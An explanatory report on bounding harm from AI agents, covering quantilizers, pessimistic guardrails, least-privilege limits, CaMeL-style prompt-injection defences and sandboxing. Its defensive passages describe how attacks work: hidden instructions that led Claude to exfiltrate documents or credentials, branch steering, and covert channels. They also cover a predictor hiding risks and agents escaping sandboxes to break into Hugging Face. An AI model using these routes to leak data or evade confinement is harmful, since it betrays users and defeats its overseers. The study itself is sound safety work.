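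The trading agent's $10,000 cap limits how much the investor can lose, but not how much harm the agent can do to others. The agent can buy $5 million worth of shares a day by reusing the same money 500 times. It could mislead other traders by placing orders and cancelling them, or spread a false rumour about a company. If 100,000 investors use the same agent, its copies control $1 billion, and they may all sell the same shares in the same minute because they run the same model.

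*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies long-term risks from AI, gives a similar example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Capping the harm to other people would require limits on what the system can do to them, such as how many orders it can place.

### When the assumptions may be false

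The $10,000 cap assumes that the broker's software really does block borrowing, and a bug could make that false. Let H be the event that unacceptable harm happens, and A the event that all the assumptions hold. Then

P(H) = P(H given A) × P(A) + P(H given not A) × P(not A).

No probability is greater than 1, so replacing P(A) and P(H given not A) with 1 can only make the right side larger:

P(H) ≤ P(H given A) + P(not A).

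A safety proof supplies only P(H given A). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about scientific estimates of very unlikely disasters. Suppose a proof puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it rests on a false assumption. Then

P(H) ≤ 0.000000001 + 0.001 = 0.001000001,

or about one in a thousand, which is a million times the figure in the proof. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. Halving the doubt about the assumption would halve the limit.

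One in a thousand is an upper limit, and the best guess may be lower. Ord and colleagues suppose that even if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand, which makes the total just over one in a million, still a thousand times the original figure. Their guess is reasonable for a natural hazard such as an asteroid. But an attacker may turn a false assumption into near-certain harm, so a security engineer should usually plan for the upper limit.

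A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The flaw may be in the theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, or in the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A computer that checks every step of a proof makes calculation errors very unlikely, but it can't check whether the model matches the world.

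The safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York had this weakness. Some people feared that the collider would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate.

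The argument had a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be around to make the argument on a planet that had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. The conclusion still held, because their corrected limit was even lower, at one in a trillion per year.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can be that sure an argument contains no mistake, but adding independent arguments reduces the doubt. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. They also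 argued that if dangerous black holes could form and last, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate of 50% as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Critics might also say that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. That reply doesn't apply to an AI system that controls a power grid, because the system has an obvious way to do harm.

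### Quantilizers

An engineer often can't list every way an agent might harm others. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method that caps expected harm without such a list. Her quantilizer needs a score for how well each action achieves the goal, and a trusted distribution, such as the actions careful people take and how often they take them. It ranks the actions by score, keeps only the best fraction, q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how common each is in the trusted distribution.

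Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the key step in deriving the cap. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The best actions have a total probability of q under γ, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. The rest get zero. For every action, therefore,

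Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

Nobody has to know which actions are harmful. It is enough to know that the trusted distribution does little harm on average.

Suppose a large investment fund uses a quantilizer with q = 0.01 whose trusted distribution consists of plans from careful traders. One plan in a million would crash the market and cost other people $1 billion, while the others do no harm. A plan drawn from the trusted distribution has an expected harm of $1,000, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $100,000. It reaches that figure if the disastrous plan scores in the top 1%, which gives the plan a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected. A system that always took the highest-scoring plan might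 cause the crash every time, at a cost of $1 billion. But the quantilizer doesn't limit how large the harm can be, and it could still cause the crash on its first day.

Taylor also proved that quantilization gets the highest expected score of any strategy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution. A common alternative is to maximise the score minus a penalty for unusual actions. As Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* (2019), this can settle on a single action with unlimited hidden harm, so it has no comparable guarantee.

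The guarantee depends on harm never being negative. Otherwise, the careful traders' plans might look harmless on average only because the great unnoticed good some do offsets the great unnoticed damage others do. A quantilizer could then discard the good plans and keep the damaging ones. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, a system has a guarantee only if it copies the trusted distribution exactly.

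Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a misleading guide to the real goal. In a pinball game, for example, a player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human play did better at the real goal than agents that maximised the score. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, where the guarantee did not apply, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

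The cap covers a single choice, so it gives weaker protection when a system makes many. If the fund's quantilizer chooses a new plan every day and each day's harm is independent of the others, the daily caps add up to $25 million over 250 trading days.

The probability of harm can increase much more when the harm depends on a combination of days. Suppose that on any given day one careful trader in 100 buys heavily into a certain small company, and that doing so ten days in a row would let the buyer control the market in its shares. A trader who decides independently each day has a (1/100)¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, chance of doing this. But if those purchases make up the best-scoring 1% every day, the quantilizer makes them every day and is certain to take control. The combination becomes 100¹⁰ times likelier, even though no daily choice becomes more than 100 times likelier. Over T steps, the probability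 of a harmful combination can grow by a factor of up to (1/q)^T.

The fund could instead apply the quantilizer once, to whole ten-day plans. The disastrous combination would then be at most 100 times more likely, with a chance of at most 10⁻¹⁸. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2018) extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm for it. But someone still has to supply the trusted distribution, which is harder for long plans than for single actions because there are fewer examples.

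If the trusted distribution is unsafe, the cap helps little. With an expected harm of $10 million, the fund's cap would be $1 billion. A developer could train a language model on human writing and ask it what a good person would do, but Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, points out that the model might imitate someone who only thinks of themselves as good. A search for unusually capable answers might also find those of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer becomes more capable than the model it samples from only by becoming more dangerous. It also needs many attempts, about a thousand to find one plan in the best thousandth. One reader replied that the purpose was to be safer than a maximiser, and this modest claim holds despite Jermyn's objections if the trusted distribution is safe.

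*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers what happens when the trusted distribution is only a learned imitation of a person. Staying close to the imitation rules out actions the system knows the person would never take, but it may permit actions the person might never take. The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which avoids both kinds of action and asks for help when it is unsure. In an extreme case, this imitator rules out every action, and the system can do nothing without a human.

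### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) applies similar pessimism directly to harm. It describes a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the risk may be too high. The guardrail could serve as the checking step in guaranteed safe AI, a research programme aimed at quantitative proofs of safety.

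A guardrail can bound the risk of an AI system's actions by working like a cautious committee. Each member holds a different theory about the world, and one of the theories is correct. If the committee votes, the majority may outvote the member who is right. If it acts only when its most worried member thinks an action is safe enough, the true risk can't be higher than that member's estimate. But a large committee will usually include someone who is worried about everything, so the guardrail ignores theories that the evidence has made implausible.

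Suppose the trading agent proposes to sell a large block of shares, and the guardrail has four theories about what will happen.

| Theory | Plausibility given the data | Predicted chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Other traders absorb the sale | 70% | 0.1% |
| Prices dip briefly | 20% | 1% |
| Some automated traders copy the sale | 8% | 30% |
| Most automated traders copy the sale | 2% | 90% |

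The weighted average is about 4.5%, so a guardrail that used the average and allowed risks up to 5% would approve the sale. The pessimistic guardrail goes down the list from the most plausible theory. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least α times the combined plausibility of that theory and all those above it. With α = 5%, it keeps the top three and drops the last, whose plausibility of 2% is less than 5% of the combined 100%. The highest remaining prediction is 30%, so the guardrail blocks the sale.

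Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the plausibility that the true theory had before any data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance predicted by any theory still on the list.

This works because real-world data rarely make the true theory look very implausible. The chance that its plausibility ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise, its plausibility stays above α, so the guardrail never drops it, and the highest prediction on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

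More confidence makes the cap looser. If the four theories started equally plausible, at 25% each, then α = 5% gives a confidence of just under 80%. For 99% confidence, α has to be below 1% × 25% = 0.25%. That puts the last theory back on the list, which raises the cap from 30% to 90%.

The proof requires the guardrail's set of theories to include the true one, and that theory must have some plausibility at the start. Choosing α requires a lower limit on that initial plausibility. The guardrail also has to calculate how plausible each theory is, which takes far too much computation for any realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the calculation with neural networks, but acknowledge an agent might learn to exploit the errors.

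A simpler version of the result applies when each observation is an independent draw from an unchanging source. After enough data, the guardrail can rely on just the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and the assumption fails when an agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

The guardrail learns about harm from records, which creates a subtler problem. The theory that harm has occurred and the theory that somebody has recorded harm make identical predictions until the recording fails or the agent tampers with it. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay on the guardrail's list of plausible theories. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

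### What the simulation found

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Pulling a lever earns a reward, but a reward above a certain threshold makes the machine explode, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. The agent starts with 1,024 equally plausible theories about the levers and plays for up to 25 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 games and compared the pessimistic guardrail with one that used the average prediction and one that used the true theory, which would be unknown in practice.

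With α close to 0, the pessimistic guardrail rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and very little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The proof's guarantee applies in this game only when α is below 1/1,024, at the cautious end of the range. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding.

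This only weakly supports pessimism, because the guardrail that used the average also prevented every explosion when its threshold was strict enough. But the game favoured averaging because the agent's starting beliefs were exactly right. The simulation chose the true theory at random from the 1,024 theories that the agent considered equally likely. Nobody can expect such accurate beliefs outside a simulation, and averaging is riskier when the starting beliefs give too little weight to a dangerous theory.

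Even the cheating guardrail had a high rate of explosions when it allowed a 10% risk in each round. If every lever pulled carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A guardrail that checks one action at a time therefore needs a risk limit per action much lower than the risk the owner would accept for the whole task.

Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action is disastrous, and one such theory is enough to block the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. An agent that runs a hospital's power supply can kill people by doing nothing, so blocking every action is unsafe there, even if it may seem safe for a trading agent.

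### Later work on cautious systems

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents a method that caps the expected total cost over many steps. At each step, the system adds the costs so far to the cost of handing over to a trusted controller, assuming the worst plausible behaviour of its surroundings. If the budget is 100, the costs so far are 60 and a handover would cost at most 30, the system can continue. It hands over permanently before the total reaches 100. Because the cap covers all the steps together, the expected cost can't keep growing as it does when every round carries a 10% risk. The method still requires a controller that is safe to hand over to and a set of plausible behaviours that includes the real one.

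Bengio's group has since focused on the system that makes the predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. It would keep several competing theories, because relying on one can produce answers that are wrong and overconfident.

A guardrail built on such a predictor would fail if the predictor had harmful goals and hid the risks. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. In their proposal, training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, which rules out some common forms of reinforcement learning. It would also present most human writing as claims that somebody made, so that the predictor explains people's goals without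 adopting them.

The argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 40 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. Real errors might share a cause, so rather than this kind of independence, the theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among all possible ones and that training does not favour them. The inequality for doubtful assumptions applies here too, and the chance that training favours them in some unexpected way is likely to be much larger than any figure derived from the theorem.

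The 2026 guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, which should reduce over-caution where inaction is also dangerous. But it caps the harm that a well-informed predictor would estimate from the data, and even an honest predictor will underestimate a danger if the data understate it. Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. They also list requirements for separating facts from claims but don't give a complete method.

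The predictor's answers also have to be consistent with each other. The probability of a crash should equal the sum, over all possible causes, of the probability of each cause times the probability of a crash given that cause. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that if a predictor breaks this rule, its answers depend on how someone divides up the question. An agent could then get a dangerous action past a guardrail by describing it differently.

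### True but useless

A cap can be correct but too loose to be useful. For example, the probability of disaster is at most 100% for every system. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper includes a weaker formula whose cap can exceed 100%. It divides the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm by δ times the starting plausibility of the true theory. For the share sale, the highest product is 8% × 30% = 0.024. With 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) and equal starting plausibilities of 0.25, the cap on the probability of a crash is 0.024/(0.01 × 0.25) = 9.6, or 960%, which is correct but of no use to the broker.

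*Lumos* (2025) certifies limits on how often a language model responds safely to a request that comes with a jailbreak, which is text meant to make the model ignore its safety rules. For one request to a small Llama model, the certified range was about 4% to 95%, so the model could be nearly always safe or nearly always unsafe. For three other requests, a small Qwen model responded safely at most 21% of the time, which is enough to reject it for any use where those responses matter.

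Whether a cap is too loose depends on the decision. The trading agent might never lose more than $50 in a day, but a $10,000 cap is tight enough for an investor who can afford to lose that much. If a regulator requires a risk below one in 100,000, a cap of one in a million is good enough, even if the true risk is one in a billion. A cap of one in a thousand wouldn't be evidence that the system is dangerous, but it would leave the regulator unable to decide, because the true risk could be above or below the requirement.

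Engineers can usually lower a cap on the probability of harm by assuming more, but each added assumption may be false. Suppose one method gives a cap of one in a million if its assumptions hold, with a 5% chance that at least one is false. A second method gives a cap of 1%, with a 0.1% chance that at least one of its assumptions is false. If H is the harm and A is the event that all of a method's assumptions hold, then P(H) ≤ P(H given A) + P(not A). The overall caps are about 5% and 1.1%, so the second method gives the better guarantee even though its cap under its assumptions is higher.

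## Limiting what an AI system is permitted to do

Engineers can limit what an AI system has access to even when they can't predict how it will fail. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely. But an agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with its access if it failed completely, grows as the agent becomes more capable and gets more access. By 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do in 2025.

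A safer agent can have a worse worst case. Suppose training makes an agent's failures ten times rarer, and its owner responds by trusting it with 100 times as much money. If each failure loses all the money, the average loss rises tenfold and the worst-case loss rises a hundredfold.

Anthropic sets different limits for different users. Its chat product runs code in a temporary workspace on Anthropic's servers, away from the user's files. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, can read files on the user's computer, but by default it can change only those in the project folder and can't use the network. Claude Cowork, for office workers, can reach only the folders its user selects, and the user can make a folder read-only or forbid deletions. A programmer can usually judge whether a command is dangerous, but an office worker often can't, so Cowork's limits have to hold without the user's help.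 Sometimes no limit seems sufficient. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model could do too much damage to be released in April 2026.

### Least privilege

These limits apply least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a component should have only the permissions its present task needs. According to *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), authority should be minimal, explicit and granted only when a task requires it. The security researcher David Sancho argues in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (2026) that an agent's permissions now matter more for security than its intelligence.

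*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Removing unnecessary tools is only a first step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends limiting when an agent can use a tool, which recipient, file or amount it can specify, how much data it gets back, and how much authority it can pass to another agent. For example, an agent could be allowed to reply to one person about one invoice, rather than to use email in general.

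Even a permission for one resource can be too broad. Anthropic let Cowork contact the company's own servers because the product can't work otherwise. An outsider then reported that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The upload would be allowed because the servers were on the approved list. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the user's own session credentials. It concluded that permission to contact a site amounts to permission to use everything the site offers.

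Spending limits cap how much money an agent can use, and rate limits cap how often it can act. A rate limit bounds the total harm only if somebody eventually stops the agent. If the agent can take r actions a day, each doing at most h of harm, and someone stops it after t days, then

total harm ≤ r × h × t.

An agent that can make 20 payments of $50 a day can lose $3,000 in three days, or $30,000 in a month if nobody checks.

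### What an email assistant could do

Suppose an office manager gives an AI assistant full access to a mailbox of 40,000 messages and a payment card with a $20,000 limit. The assistant summarises new mail, answers routine questions and pays small invoices. The manager then adds restrictions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Restriction added | Most damage the assistant could still do |
|---|---|
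| None | Leak or permanently delete 40,000 messages, send unlimited email in the manager's name, spend $20,000, and help an attacker take over accounts that reset passwords by email |
| Password resets go to a separate mailbox | The same, minus the account takeovers |
| Access to the last 30 days of mail only | Leak or delete about 1,200 messages at any one time; sending and spending unchanged |
| Deleted mail stays recoverable for 60 days | The same, but deletions become permanent only if nobody notices for 60 days |
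| Email to 200 known contacts only | Leak the messages to those contacts, or deceive them; spending unchanged |
| At most 20 emails a day | The same leak, but no more than 20 deceptive emails a day |
| At most $500 a month in payments | The same, with losses of up to $500 a month |
| The manager approves every email and payment | The same, if the manager approves everything |

The limit of 20 emails a day does almost nothing to prevent leaks, because one email can carry all 1,200 messages as an attachment. Limiting recipients helps more, but it doesn't protect known contacts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker might get an assistant to ask a coworker to approve something risky or ignore a security alert.

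Anthropic lists human approval among the ways to cap the blast radius. Approval makes a harmful action less likely but does not reduce the worst case, because a tired manager might approve any action. It is still worth requiring for irreversible actions, such as sending a confidential file, provided that the other limits hold when the manager makes a mistake.

### Instructions hidden in data

The assistant could fail because of its own mistake or goal, but an outsider can also make it fail through prompt injection, for example by hiding an instruction in an email. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the email's text as one stream of words. The programmer Simon Willison, who named the problem, wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model obey one part of its input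 and treat the rest only as information.

A common defence is a filter, often another AI model, meant to recognise attacks. Willison considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. Attackers who adapt to their target have defeated many such filters. Training the agent's own model to resist attacks has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

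Filters can also block too much. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 tasks in which websites and emails contained useful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. With no defence, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks succeeded. A filter called ProtectAI cut the attack success rate to under 1%, but the agent then completed none of the tasks, even without an attack. PromptGuard2, a more permissive filter, left ordinary performance intact but let 27% of attacks succeed.

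Ordinary software can enforce a limit without having to decide whether a request is an attack. A payment program that rejects anything over $50 will do so however persuasive an email asking for more is. But software enforces only the rules somebody wrote, and a rule that allows email to known contacts allows deceptive messages as well as helpful ones. The code may also have bugs. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up, while components the company had built itself failed.

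Filters are weakest when the harmful request comes from the user. In a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but asked it to send secret credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. A filter would have found nothing unusual, because the employee appeared to have asked for the transfer. Limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data would have prevented it no matter who asked.

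### How CaMeL works

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere describe CaMeL, a system that puts such limits around an agent. It extends Willison's earlier proposal to have a model without tools read any untrusted text, so that a second model, which has tools, never reads it.

Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. Following the descriptions by Willison and by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

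1. A planning model sees the manager's request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program to open the notes, find the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter gives them to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the required format, such as an email address.
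4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Any value derived from the notes inherits their tags.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a rule written in code. The policy might allow the email only if the recipient is trusted. Otherwise the interpreter refuses, or asks the manager.

An instruction planted in the notes to delete all the manager's files has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes files. But if someone has replaced Bob's address with their own, the program will still try to send the document. Willison's original design would have allowed this. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the notes, so the policy can stop the email.

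Untrusted text can't add actions to the plan, though it can influence which existing branches the interpreter follows and change the values the plan uses, subject to the policies. This guarantee depends on the interpreter, tags and policies being correct, but it doesn't require either model to detect an attack.

Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, wrote that the idea seemed an important advance. Willison called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and liked that it relied on established security engineering instead of more AI.

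### How many tasks an agent can still complete

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before seeing any of the information the program will use, which makes some tasks harder and others impossible. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its completion rate as 67% on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks such as handling email and paying bills. In a later test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), and none of 629 attacks on it succeeded. The SecureClaw system, which is less restrictive, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for this test, and the gap between 67% and 30% suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up.

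*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planners seem to cope better with having to plan without seeing untrusted data. In a separate test, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test even without CaMeL, so the result is weak evidence of how much protection CaMeL adds to the strongest models.

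On Li and colleagues' 60 tasks, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks, whichever model it used. The researchers designed every task so that the agent had to change its plan in response to what it found, which only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation. The zero completion rate is therefore a fair result for that kind of work, but not an estimate of how CaMeL would do on ordinary office work.

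Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking seem even less suited to advance planning. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long programs with fallback branches for events such as an unexpected pop-up. Agents using large commercial models kept up to 57% of their unprotected performance with five attempts per task, and about half that with one.

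### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes much better than it controls their content. If the manager asks the agent to email today's calendar to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can't redirect the email unless the policies allow it, but it might still put false information in the message. Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated "branch steering", in which misleading content on a screen leads the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Checks by additional AI models did not reliably stop this attack.

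The guarantee can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL, but an attack still succeeded. The first agent correctly treated some text from a database as untrusted, but that text later became part of the instructions to another agent, which trusted them. Their solution sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, which reduced successful attacks in their test to zero but lowered completion rates by another 3.2 points on average.

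Tallam and Miller object that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types. Its planner would probably have followed the prompt in Anthropic's exercise, although a policy protecting the credentials could still have blocked the leak. They also point out that an outside observer might infer a secret from how long a program runs or how many times it repeats a step.

A planning model with a harmful goal of its own is a more serious problem for bounding catastrophic harm. Separating instructions from data doesn't help when the instructions themselves are harmful, so the policies would be the only part of CaMeL still limiting the damage. Someone has to write and maintain these policies for every tool, and each one applies to only one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. This check can enforce rules such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer",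 but it also rejects some safe plans.

### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several ways to keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
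| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Data can do nothing to the model; a hostile request can still choose from the menu |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading any data | Change the details of those actions, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
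| Two models | The planner handles untrusted values by name without seeing them | Change those values |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the choice of action, but not the wording of the answer |

The simplest designs are the least flexible. An action selector would suit a shop's chatbot that only looks up orders and links to settings pages, but it couldn't summarise the manager's mail. Map-reduce could find all the invoices in the mailbox, and a hostile email could at worst be mistaken for one. For the full email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planning in advance and the two-model design. They expect little loss of usefulness from either, because incoming mail should rarely determine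 what the assistant does next. In both designs, however, a hostile email could still alter a reply.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" says that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, and it recommends building agents for particular jobs instead. These agents are less flexible, but their owners can much more easily work out how much harm a failure could cause.

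### Broad access and habitual approval

Engineers' main objection is that people want agents because they can handle unexpected tasks, so nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance. A phone app does roughly the same things every day, while a language model, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, is more like all possible programs at once, and the person giving it a task may know nothing about security. Developers respond by granting broad access and asking the user to approve risky steps, which leads to approval fatigue, where users habitually approve requests without reading them.

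Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. A careful user would do the same if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that human oversight isn't working as intended, although Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* takes it as evidence of that. A better test is to show people requests they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up allowed 96 of the 238 that overstepped the task, or 40%. If each such request had an independent 40% chance of approval, an attacker who could trigger five would have a 92% chance of getting at least one approved.

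In the experiment's initial sample, people who wrote their own rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points, but the result does not support the idea that users would write good policies.

One response is to ask users for permission less often. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a restricted environment, permission requests fell by 84%. Tallam and Miller would let agents read non-sensitive data without asking, require a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files when untrusted data is involved, and reserve the strictest approval for irreversible or external actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing users whether they can undo an action and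 warns designers against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want.

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. This works well when the agent makes a bad edit to a file, which they can reverse, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent an email.

Software can also make some permission decisions for the user. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose basing automatic decisions on the factors that influence users' own choices. Anthropic's automatic mode uses an AI model to judge commands, which wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones and misses about 17% of actions that go further than the user wanted. That may well be better than a tired person would do, but it is still a filter, and Anthropic presents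 it as one layer of protection inside a restricted environment.

Permissions can also change during a task. In tests of *DRIFT* (2025), a small model completed 63.6% of AgentDojo tasks without protection and 43.2% with rules fixed at the start. Letting the system revise its rules during the task raised completion to 58.5%, with 5.4% of attacks succeeding. On Li and colleagues' harder tasks, DRIFT lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to 30%. An owner might accept a 5.4% success rate for attacks on an assistant that can lose $500 a month. For an agent that could shut down a power grid, the owner would need fixed limits on its most dangerous actions, even if it then completed fewer tasks.

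## Isolating AI systems from the outside world

A spending limit or a blocked folder restrains an agent only if the agent can't get around the software that enforces it. Isolation is meant to prevent that by letting the agent affect other systems only through permitted channels, such as a screen that displays its answers. An isolated agent can still write bad code or delete its own files, but the damage should stay inside the enclosure, which programmers call a sandbox. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of theirs and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

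### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the basic difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Suppose a customer uses someone else's tax program. The program has to read the customer's financial records, but it must not pass them to the person who wrote it. Lampson called the task of guaranteeing this the confinement problem.

The program could leak the records by saving them in a file that its author can read later. It could also misuse a legitimate channel, meaning an output that the customer expects. If the author receives a copy of the bill, for example, the program could choose the cents in the total to reveal something about the customer's income. Or it could use a hidden channel (Lampson called it "covert"), which nobody designed to carry information. The tax program could send ones and zeros to a second program on the same machine by keeping the processor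 busy or idle for a second at a time, which would make the second program run slower or faster.

A program that can't call any other program is much easier to confine but rarely useful. Lampson's more practical rule was that any program that a confined program calls must be trusted or confined too. A sandbox that can send requests to a file server, for instance, is no more secure than the file server.

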